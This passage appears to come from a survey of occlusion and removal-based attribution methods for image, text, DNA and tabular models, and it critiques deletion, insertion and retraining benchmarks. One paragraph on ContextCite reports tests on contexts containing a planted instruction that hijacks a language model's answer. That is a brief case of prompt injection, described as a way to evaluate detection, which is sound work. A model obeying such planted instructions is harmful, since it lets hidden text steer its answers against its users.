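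*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on networks that label every pixel of a photograph. In the deletion test, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked 20% of the pixels inside an object with an average value and measured how far the network's confidence in that object fell. Occlusion on a fixed grid did best. In the insertion test, they restored those pixels to an otherwise empty image, and a gradient-based method with broad, smooth maps came first on both datasets. The researchers decided not to rank methods by insertion alone. The same caution should apply to deletion, because occlusion computes its scores in much the same way as the deletion test.

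The deletion test still has some value because it measures how the network's output changes when regions of the image are removed, and a map that fails it badly is a poor guide to those changes. But occlusion maps are also made by removing regions, so a good deletion score for one partly shows only that repeating the experiment gives the same result.

### How the fill value picks the winner

Deletion scores, like occlusion maps, depend on the values that replace the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) computed deletion and insertion scores for more than 20,000 explanations of a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, using up to 11 fills such as zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking of the attribution methods changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could probably find a fill that favoured a preferred method.

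This can happen even in a linear model with two pixels. Let f = x₁ + 3x₂ and x = (6, 1), so that f = 9. Occlusion with a fill of 0 gives scores of 6 and 3 and ranks the first pixel higher. The gradient gives 1 and 3 and ranks the second pixel higher. Now compare two ways of removing a pixel, setting it to zero or darkening it by 1:

| Map | Deletion curve, set to zero | Deletion curve, darken by 1 |
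|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with zeros | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 8, 5 |
| Gradient | 9, 6, 0 | 9, 6, 5 |

Occlusion does better on the first test, and the gradient does better on the second. Both maps are correct. The occlusion map shows what happens when a pixel is set to zero, and the gradient shows what happens when every pixel changes by the same amount. If we recompute the occlusion map by darkening pixels instead, its scores become 1 and 3 and it ties with the gradient. In a linear model, an occlusion map that uses the same fill as the test always gets the best possible deletion score.

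Picard and colleagues prove the result for setting pixels to zero in general. With this test, occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input are all optimal for linear models. They also state that gradient saliency is optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels. This claim seems to have the wrong sign, because such noise brightens pixels on average and so raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The gradient's order would be best for noise that darkens pixels. Their broader point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, but also on the pixel values when pixels are set to zero.

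Insertion rankings were much more stable for the ResNet50. An insertion curve begins with an image made entirely of fill. Picard and colleagues measured how far each image along the curve lay from the nearest training image in the network's features, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. The stable ranking may therefore mostly reflect how quickly each map brings the image close to the training data. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, comes from images that are still fairly normal. Other researchers had proposed subtracting one score from the other as a remedy, but this didn't make the rankings stable.

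None of the usual fills both removed the information and kept the image familiar to the network. The researchers therefore generated a fill for each network, an image that makes the network's second-to-last layer output values close to zero. This fill was a better compromise between the two aims, but using a different fill for each network makes it harder to compare scores between networks.

### Optimising the score directly

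If the area under these curves measured faithfulness, the best way to explain a network would be to optimise that area. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimise it with Ra-NEM. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to rank the pixels of any image. Each time, they pick a random number k, keep only the k highest-ranked pixels and adjust the second network so that the classifier becomes more confident in its original answer. Repeating this for many values of k approximates the area under the insertion curve.

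They tested nine methods, not including plain occlusion, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so a higher score is better. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM scored 0.494, RISE 0.422, integrated gradients 0.374 and gradient saliency 0.294. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Ra-NEM was also the fastest, averaging 0.004 seconds compared with almost 13 for RISE.

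The order of three methods stayed the same when the researchers varied the fill on one convolutional network:

| Fill | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks, though, from 0.199 with a zero fill to 0.063 with a blur fill. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three fills, so the comparison doesn't test it on an unfamiliar fill.

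Once a method has trained on a score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that its maps are faithful. The second network could improve the area by picking pixels that hold evidence, but it could equally do so by picking pixels whose replacement disturbs the classifier for other reasons, as when black patches led ResNet-50 to predict crossword puzzles. Ra-NEM passed a version of the randomisation test, with a correlation of only 0.051 between maps before and after the classifier's weights were scrambled, but random noise would pass that test too. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-NEM sometimes focuses on the wrong areas, because it predicts a ranking without testing it on the image.

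Their analysis also shows that a single ranking can be best at every point of the curve only if the best set of k pixels is always contained in the best set of k + 1. The earlier function f = x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ breaks this rule, since the best single region is the third and the best pair is the first and second. Møller and colleagues agree that the condition is unrealistic for many models, so even a perfect score on these curves would be a compromise between set sizes.

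Ordinary occlusion still does well in recent comparisons. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a classifier together with a network that covers the unneeded parts of each image with noise. They then compared the learned masks with occlusion maps of the same classifier on 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Map | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
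|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 57.20% | 18.66% |
| Learned mask | 57.46% | 16.01% |

The insertion scores are nearly equal, and the researchers report no margin of error. The mask has a clearer lead in deletion, but occlusion had the steeper curves for roughly the first 20% of the pixels, which people look at first on a heat map. The mask caught up later, much as integrated gradients did with the handwritten zero.

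The test replaced pixels with noise matched to each image's average and spread. The classifier had been trained on images masked with this kind of noise, which makes its outputs on the test images more meaningful than usual. But the mask network had been trained with the same noise, so the test resembled its training too. Repeating the test with a different fill would show whether the mask network's lead in deletion depends on using the same noise in training and testing.

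### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy is still high, the removed pixels can't have been essential. They ran the test for 18 ways of computing maps on three datasets and trained five networks for every setting.

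The original ResNet-50 was right only 0.5% of the time when a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs were replaced. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53% accuracy, compared with 76.68% for the original network on intact photographs. Most of the original drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images rather than from missing information.

The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks after the removal of the top 90% of pixels on each map. A lower number means that the map found more of the useful information:

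| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% |
| Gradient saliency | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Squared gradients, averaged over noisy copies | 11.09% |
| Variance of gradients over noisy copies | 10.41% |

The first three attribution methods did worse than picking pixels at random. The last two did far better, though they use the same gradients. They add noise to the image 15 times, compute a gradient map each time, and take either the average of the squared values or their variance. Hooker and colleagues observed that these maps tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered across the image. They did not test occlusion or the deconvnet.

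Part of that gap may come from the shape of the removed area. A retrained network can often infer isolated missing pixels from their neighbours, but removing a solid patch removes the neighbours too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, where smoothing one method's maps was enough to raise its ROAR result to the level of two slightly better methods. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give a general argument. Processing a finished map without using the model or the data can't add information about the model, yet such processing often improved the ROAR score. They found the same tendency for blurry maps to score better on three datasets and in ROAD, a variant of the test.

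A more basic objection is that the retrained network may rely on different evidence from the original. Suppose two regions contain the same evidence and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map marks only that region. If we remove it and train a new network, the new one learns to use the second region and its accuracy stays the same, so the faithful map fails the test. A map that marks both regions passes, although it is wrong about the original network. Hooker and colleagues admit that the model they evaluate isn't the one the maps came from. They argue that a drop in accuracy still very likely means that the removed pixels were informative to the original network, and that testing many levels of removal should expose redundancy. Their argument makes a pass more informative than a failure, but the faithful map in this example still fails.

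*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as mainly an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. The researchers used an image generator to produce fills for explaining why a network chose one class over a particular rival. On ROAR, occlusion with these fills did best overall among the combinations of method and fill. Some of this success may be due to blur, since ROAR tends to give blurry maps better scores and averaging over window positions makes occlusion maps smooth.

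### Planted features

Researchers can create an answer key by building the data themselves. Hooker and colleagues did this to check ROAR. They generated points with 16 features, of which only 4 contained information about the label, and trained a linear model:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0

Here z is the signal, η is a disturbance that affects all the features and ε is a little noise. The vector a is nonzero only for the first 4 features. The researchers then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

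They concluded that the test without retraining had gone wrong, but the formula suggests that it correctly identified what the existing model used. The disturbance is much stronger than the signal, and a linear model can use the 12 other features to estimate it and subtract it, just as the model of Kindermans and colleagues uses its second pixel. The trained model therefore relies on those features, and removing them damages its predictions. After retraining, a new model can cancel the disturbance with the remaining four features. ROAR, which includes this retraining, correctly identified where the information about the label was.

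Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that we know how the network uses it. *FunnyBirds* comes closer to showing this by measuring the network's response to each planted part. Hesse and colleagues rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because the birds are computer graphics, the researchers can render the same scene without the beak instead of covering it with a grey square. They also included birds with missing parts in the training images, so that removing a part wouldn't produce a kind of image that was new to the networks.

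For each test image, they removed the five parts one at a time, recorded the change in the logit and compared the ranking of these changes with the ranking in the map. Their correctness score is

correctness = 1/2 + ρ/2, averaged over all images

where ρ is the rank correlation. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a map with no relation to the measured changes would average 0.5.

The test covered 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, including RISE, LIME and integrated gradients. Every method was weak on correctness. The maps were reasonably good at finding important areas but poor at showing how important each one was. The methods' ranking also changed with the network, so a method that does well on one architecture may not do well on another. RISE, the tested method most similar to occlusion, tended to miss relevant parts, perhaps because its masks are coarse and the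 parts are small.

Plain occlusion wasn't included, but the answer key is itself a form of occlusion with a perfect fill, so it treats redundant parts as unimportant. Only 50 of the 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 possible birds are used as species, so any four parts usually identify the species. The chance that another species shares the remaining four parts is about 15% if we remove the tail and about 4% if we remove the eyes. A good network can often recognise the species with any one part missing. The measured changes may then be small and hard to rank, which could lower every method's correctness. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

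The benchmark also tests whether a map changes correctly with the class it is meant to explain, which ordinary deletion curves don't measure. The researchers chose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the image, and checked whether the map for each species favoured the pair it shares. They didn't test the deconvnet. Its maps barely change with the class, so it would probably have done badly on this test, even though it did well in the comparison by Samek and colleagues.

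### Do the maps help people?

One could also test a map by whether it helps someone predict what a network will do. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how useful attribution methods are to people, using 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios. Individual methods helped much more in some scenarios than in others. The researchers conclude that improving the scores of existing methods isn't enough and that people also need other kinds of information about a model.

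It is therefore risky to assume that a result from one task holds for another. A heat map that helps people notice that a classifier relies on the background may still be useless for telling two similar species apart, because it can mark the right place without showing which detail there matters. Deletion and insertion scores can't show whether a map will help people with a new task, since they measure how the network reacts to missing pixels and don't test how people interpret the map.

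A map can help people predict a network's answers without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg showed this with an imaginary system in which random but sensible-looking highlights signalled when to trust the model. A useful control would show some participants the output of an edge detector instead of the map. If they predicted the network's answers as well as those who saw the map, the benefit would have come from drawing attention to the image, not from information about the network. Asking people to predict the network's mistakes would make the test harder to pass by guesswork, because someone who just names the object in the photograph will match an accurate classifier most of the time.

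## What changes when the input is text or a biological sequence?

Pixel values lie on a scale, so a researcher can dim a patch gradually, blur it or paint it grey, a colour that real photographs contain. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be alike, so losing a few usually changes little. Words don't lie on such a scale, so there is no word halfway between "good" and "bad", and none is as neutral as grey. Removing even one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

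Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes with those numbers. The numbers can vary continuously, but the points between embeddings correspond to no token. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives this as a reason to distrust gradients for text, because a gradient describes tiny changes that never reach another token. A deconvnet would have the further problem that its backward pass would end in a list of numbers for each token, which can't be viewed as a picture.

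### Four ways to remove a word

Occlusion needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it is easier to apply to text than deconvolution. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) treats a word or sentence as the counterpart of Zeiler and Fergus's patch of pixels, and suggests deleting it or replacing it with the token for unknown words. Researchers also substitute other words, set the word's embedding to zero, or use a mask token, which marks a gap.

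Take the sentence "The film is not bad" and a classifier that gives it a probability of 0.80 of being positive. All the scores in this example are invented:

| Treatment of the word | What the drop measures | Drop for "not" | Drop for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The difference from a shorter sentence | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Swap it for a mask token | The difference from a sentence with a marked gap | 0.50 | 0.35 |
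| Set its embedding to zero | The difference from an input that matches no word | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Replace it with likely words | The difference from the average plausible sentence | 0.53 | 0.58 |

For the last row, suppose a language model assigns probability 0.5 to "really" in place of "not", 0.3 to "not" itself and 0.2 to "so". If the classifier's outputs for the three resulting sentences are 0.04, 0.80 and 0.05, their weighted average is 0.27, a drop of 0.53. Deletion ranks "not" first, while replacement with likely words ranks "bad" first.

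In every row, "bad" counts as evidence for a positive review. That is correct for this sentence, but it looks odd on a heat map, because a single score per word can't show that "bad" helps only alongside "not". Suppose deleting both words leaves an output of 0.50. If each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when deleted, then

output = 0.50 − 0.15 × not − 0.45 × bad + 0.90 × not × bad

Two words can each lower the output alone but raise it together. *SPEX* (2025) and *ProxySPEX* (2025) present methods that estimate such joint effects from many random masks. One test of ProxySPEX used 8n × log₂ n masks for n words, or 3,072 for 64 words. With that many masks, ProxySPEX found more influential words than a linear model without joint effects. SPEX, which needs more masks, outperformed the linear model only for sentiment analysis.

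### Erasing words one at a time

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used occlusion on networks that rate sentences from film reviews. They computed the loss, −log p(correct label), with and without a word, and averaged the relative change over all the test examples containing it:

importance = (loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it

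The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, but its reported scores follow this one. In its most accurate network, which reads each sentence in both directions, "masterpiece" scored 104, so erasing it made the loss about 105 times as large on average. A fall in the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.35 would be enough, because the loss at 0.99 is only 0.01.

The word "greatest" scored 9.5 in that network and 0.7 in a simpler one. Li and colleagues concluded that the better network is more sensitive to words that express sentiment. Confidence may explain part of the difference, since the same drop in probability gives a higher score when the initial loss is small.

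Erasing some words improved the prediction, giving them negative scores. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which is praise, and "shame" scored −0.84 in a favourable review of a film that evokes shame. These scores help locate the network's mistakes by showing where it gave a word its usual sentiment in a sentence that uses it differently.

### Removing words until almost nothing is left

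Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) did the reverse in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removing one of the least important words for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They called this input reduction. They estimated importance from gradients, which selected the same words as deleting each one in turn.

One of their models answers questions about a paragraph. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", and the model still gave the right answer, while its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, 2.3 words remained, both for these questions and for questions about photographs. In a third task, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, an average of 1.5 words of the second sentence remained.

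With these fragments, people's score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the photograph questions fell from 76% to 41%. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced input next to one shortened at random, people preferred each about equally often.

Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, because the models had never been trained to give low-confidence predictions on fragments. They then trained the models further to give less confident predictions on reduced inputs. After this training, reduction left an average of 5.0 words in the questions about paragraphs, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall.

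The results also show how a faithful explanation can look wrong. The researchers shortened the question but not the paragraph. A model that picks the most likely answer from the paragraph hardly needs the question, so low scores for the question's words would describe it correctly. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the least important word was "Broncos", although the paragraph gives practice sites for two teams. Feng and colleagues count this as a failure of the model, which the explanation correctly revealed.

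Scores also changed abruptly as words were removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, the word "advertisement" went from most to least important when one supposedly unimportant word was removed. A word's score therefore applies only to the exact sentence it was computed for.

### Filling the gap with likely words

Deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. It labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting almost any word changes the label to negative, so almost every word looks important. In a negative review, the label stays negative whichever word is deleted, so no word looks important. The scores then depend on grammar and are a poor measure of how each word affects sentiment.

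The remedy is to sample replacement words from BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, much as conditional sampling does for images. For the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", the replacements for the first word included "warm" and "beautiful", which turned the prediction positive, and "cold", which left it negative. "Forced" got a high score from this method but not from deletion.

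Across whole datasets, the new scores correlated with deletion scores at an average of 0.60 for sentence pairs, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for grammar judgement. The low figure for grammar makes sense, because deletion creates errors that BERT's replacements avoid. However, a grammar model's training data includes ungrammatical sentences, so deletion may be a reasonable test for it. The correlations show that the choice of replacement matters, but not which scores are more faithful.

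Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) used the same principle in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. In one example, a classifier rated the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the comma after "clearly" with a padding token, which normally fills empty space, lowered the probability to 0.890, which would suggest that the comma matters. With "a" in place of the comma, the probability was 0.977. With "not", it fell to 0.457, but BERT considers "not" unlikely there, so it has little weight in the average over replacements.

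BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so an exact average would take more than 30,000 forward passes at every position. Kim and colleagues therefore skip tokens with a likelihood below 0.00001.

Words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with replacements drawn from BERT and 0.175 with zeros, which makes the BERT scores more plausible. In a deletion test on 700 sentences, the area under the curve was 0.497 for BERT replacements, 0.528 for zeros and 0.517 for the unknown-word token (lower is better). BERT's advantage is small, and the test favours it by also drawing replacements from BERT.

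### Which replacement disturbs a model least?

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a similar model on two tasks, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the removed tokens with the mask token or made the model's layers ignore them. It was up to 10.5 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token, and replacing tokens with likely words often left it more than 10 points below the best method.

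This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who left out the mask token because their classifiers had never seen it in training on the task. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unfamiliar an input is. If BERT replaces "brilliant" with "dull", the classifier may correctly label a normal sentence negative, but the comparison counts this as an error. BERT also has much less context when 80% of the tokens are missing than when Kim and colleagues replace only one.

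Hase and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong with a mask token. Suppose a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The classifier's output for this input depends largely on the random numbers that training started from, so a second classifier trained on the same dictionary could give every word a different score.

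They recommend adding a second version of each training example with only 5% to 50% of its tokens left. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on text with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

However, explanations of the retrained models often did worse on deletion tests. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were inflated because unfamiliar inputs made it easy to push the model's confidence to an extreme. Another possible reason is that the retrained models had learned to rely on more of the words, as a convolutional network may do when it trains on masked photographs.

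### Removing passages from a language model's context

Current language models often answer from a context of documents or search results. Removing a whole passage leaves readable text, which makes unfamiliar inputs less of a concern. The output is now a piece of writing instead of a class, so researchers keep the original answer R and compute how probable the model finds it without a passage s:

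score(s) = log p(R given the question and the full context) − log p(R given the question and the context without s)

If the answer's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the score is log 10, or about 2.3.

Removing each passage in turn takes one forward pass per passage, plus one for the full context. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made this over 300 times faster with three shortcuts. It reuses the computations for the text before the removed passage, tests whole paragraphs before the sentences inside them, and uses a smaller model from the same family. On one set of questions, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so one sentence seldom made up for the removal of another in the same paragraph. Using a smaller model is riskier, because the scores then describe that model instead of the original.

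*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach to sentences. It removes random combinations of sentences and fits a linear model to predict the resulting log-odds of the answer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, 32 combinations were enough for a context of 98 sentences, compared with the 99 passes needed to remove sentences one at a time.

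The ContextCite paper tests its method on contexts with a planted instruction that hijacks the model's answer. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the planted text got the highest score. This is good evidence that the method can identify text that influenced the answer, because the answer itself shows that the model followed the instruction.

### High scores that do not identify the source

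The usual measure of faithfulness here is the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of removing random sets of sentences. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) report scores of 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite with three models on three datasets. They note that the measure favours ContextCite, which is fitted to almost the same effects, much as deletion tests favour occlusion maps.

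Removal methods did much worse in *Cited but Unused* (2026), which tested how well they detect when a model cites a passage for a claim the model actually took from memory. The paper measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Removing single passages scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and ContextCite, tested on one of them, scored 0.507. These results and the earlier ones can both be correct, since ContextCite can predict the effect of removing text without revealing where a claim came from.

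A model's memory of its training text is one reason for the gap. Trinh and colleagues trained models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them contexts that mixed passages from those texts with unfamiliar ones. Four removal-based methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after training, with an overlap of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. None of the methods distinguished familiar passages from unfamiliar ones much better than chance.

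Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because the passage still supports the answer. But the trained model may depend less on a passage it has memorised, in which case the lower score is accurate. A low score still does not prove that the passage is irrelevant, so dropping the passage from the evidence shown to a user would be a mistake.

Repetition is the other reason. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined long documents with charts and tables, where the text often restates a figure from a chart. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions depended on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. The researchers masked the marked location, then every known copy, and counted how many correct answers survived:

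| Model | Marked location masked | All known copies masked | Facts without a copy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

The first two columns rest on only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap between them is large for all four models. Masking one location tests only whether the model needs that location, so testing whether it needs the fact in the input requires masking all the copies. Yuan and colleagues stress that neither test shows which copy the model read. Answers that remain after all known copies are masked may come from memory, guesses or copies the annotators missed.

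Shapley values would share the credit between copies, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that computing them exactly is feasible only for a few documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a point for any set of sources is the highest rating in that set. If two sources support a point at 0.8 and 0.4, the first gets 0.6 of the credit and the second gets 0.2. However, these scores measure support, and a source can support an answer without having influenced it.

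Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, prefer to credit only information that the rest of the context lacks. They compare this to asking for directions, where the first person to give them should get the credit and anyone who repeats them should get none. But their formula gives zero to both of two identical passages, as ordinary occlusion does.

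### Changing DNA one base at a time

DNA is also a string of symbols, but its alphabet has only four letters, the bases A, C, G and T. Researchers train networks to predict from such a string how active a gene is, for example. They can then try every alternative at each position, a procedure called in silico mutagenesis:

score(i) = f(x) − average of f(x with base i changed to each of the three others)

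Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for a sequence with an A at some position, and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 when the A is changed to C, G and T. The average of those three outputs is 0.5, so the position's score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The separate outputs are more informative than this score because they show that G gives almost as high an output as A.

Substituting one base or amino acid always gives a valid sequence that a real mutation could produce, so the method needs neither an artificial fill nor a second model to suggest replacements. A sequence of 1,000 bases has 3,000 such variants. Proteins are built from 20 amino acids, so a protein 300 amino acids long has 19 × 300 = 5,700.

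A changed sequence can be valid but still unusual. For example, a single change may stop a protein from folding, and a network trained only on working proteins may respond unpredictably to it. A change can also create a new signal while destroying the old one.

To remove a longer stretch, researchers again have to choose a fill. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) replaces whole elements with N, the letter for an unknown base, in a model that reads 131,072 bases at a time. If long runs of N are rare in training, this has the same weakness as a grey square. *Multi-modal single-cell foundation models via dynamic token adaptation* (2025) replaces 100 bases around the start of a gene with a random sequence, and the predicted activity there falls sharply. Random DNA is valid, but a random 100-base sequence has about a 2% chance of containing a particular six-base pattern. Averaging over several random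 fills reduces the effect of these chance matches.

The main remaining weakness is repetition. Proteins that control genes bind to short patterns called motifs, and a sequence may contain the same motif twice. If one copy is enough for the network's full output, both score zero, much like the two golden retrievers. Testing all pairs of changes would reveal this, but a sequence of 1,000 bases has about 4.5 million such pairs. Changing all copies of a motif together takes far less computation, but the researcher has to know the motif beforehand, and finding motifs is often the purpose of the map.

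*MEDNA-DFM* (2026) reports a test with known patterns. The model predicts where DNA carries a methyl group, a small chemical tag. In fruit fly sequences with the tag, the researchers changed the motif GAGG to CTCC, or runs of AAAA to TATA, which keeps the proportions of A and T to G and C the same:

| Sequences | Share of tagged sites the model recognised |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% |
| GAGG changed | 88.1% |
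| AAAA changed | 85.7% |

The paper describes these drops as a substantial failure to recognise the sites, but the model still found more than 85% of them. The model therefore uses both patterns but can usually find a site when only one of them is changed. Changing both at once would show whether each pattern makes up for the loss of the other. The test also needs repeating with a replacement other than TATA, because TATA is part of a well-known signal near the start of many genes.

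Researchers can test the effect of repetition more directly with artificial sequences. *inMOTIFin* (2025) presents software that inserts single or grouped motifs into DNA sequences and can mask or move them. A researcher could train a network on such sequences, then compare its maps for a sequence with one copy of a motif and a sequence with two. If the motif stands out in the first map and fades in the second, but changing both copies together still lowers the output, then the network uses the motif and repetition has hidden it in the second map.

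## What changes when the input is a signal, a time series or a table?

Unlike words and DNA bases, measurements have a zero, and it usually means something. A heart rate of zero means the heart has stopped. A body temperature of zero is impossible in a living patient, and a run of zeros in the middle of a smooth recording adds an abrupt step at each end that a network may respond to.

Alishiri and Arzani (2026), in *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data*, used occlusion on blood speeds, where zero means that the blood is still. They trained a network to predict the friction of blood against the wall of a brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, from the speed of the blood on a plane through it. They then set the speeds in one quarter of the plane to zero and measured how much the prediction error rose. The resulting input had still blood right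 beside flowing blood. Setting speeds to zero changes a fast-flowing quarter far more than a slow one, so the scores partly reflect where the blood is fast.

Many researchers first standardise their data by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Setting a value to zero then replaces it with the column's average. This is a milder change, but the average can still be impossible in combination with the remaining values.

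### A taxpayer who cannot exist

Suppose a table lists people's income and the tax they paid, in thousands of dollars, and everyone pays a fifth of their income. A model predicts take-home pay as income − tax. For someone who earns 50 and pays 10, the output is 40. The average person earns 30 and pays 6, and another row belongs to someone who earns 100 and pays 20. Replacing one value at a time gives these drops in the output:

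| Fill | New income | Drop | New tax | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50 | 0 | −10 |
| Average of the column | 30 | 20 | 6 | −4 |
| Value from the other row | 100 | −50 | 20 | 10 |
| Value that fits the rest of the row | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The top three fills all create people who can't exist, such as someone who earns 30 and pays 10 in tax. Values taken from other rows are each real, but their combination still isn't. The conditional sample in the last row avoids this, but both scores are zero, as they were for the two identical pixels earlier. In real data, which are less tidy, people who pay 10 in tax might earn 48 on average. Income would then score 2, which measures only how far this person's income departs from what the tax suggests.

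Impossible people are a problem because the training data don't determine the model's output for them. In this table, income − tax, 0.8 × income and 4 × tax give the same answer for every real person. With the average as the fill, 0.8 × income gives scores of 16 for income and 0 for tax, while 4 × tax gives the reverse. If the model follows one of these formulas, the scores help identify it. But a flexible model may follow none of them for impossible people, and its output can be close to arbitrary.

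Replacing both columns together avoids the problem. Someone who earns 30 and pays 6 in tax does exist, and the drop is 16 under all three formulas. However, this method gives only a single score for income and tax combined.

### Shuffling one column

To measure a column's importance across a whole table, researchers often shuffle its values among the rows and record how much the prediction error rises. This applies the "value from another row" fill to every row at once. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019; published with Zhou in 2021) argue against shuffling when columns are correlated. (This is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker, who led the work on ROAR.) Hooker and Mentch point out that if a table records both sex and pregnancy, shuffling tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

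The simulated data had 2,000 rows and ten features, and the output was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1 and should have ranked equally, but two of them were correlated at 0.9. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked the features correctly.

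A smaller simulation shows why. The output depended only on x₁, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so the real points lay along a diagonal. Shuffling spread the test points over the whole square, including corners with almost no training data. In those corners, each tree predicted the average of whichever distant training points shared its last branch. Because some trees had branched on x₂, the prediction changed with x₂, which made an irrelevant feature look important. With neural networks, the problem was instead that outputs in those corners varied a lot from one trained network to the next.

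Hooker and Mentch compared alternatives to ordinary shuffling that draw values conditionally, retrain the model without the column, or retrain it on the shuffled column. The alternatives agreed and gave the correlated pair less importance, since each feature could partly replace the other. On bicycle rental data, temperature looked important after ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after shuffling and retraining. As with ROAR, though, the retrained model may rely on different evidence from the original.

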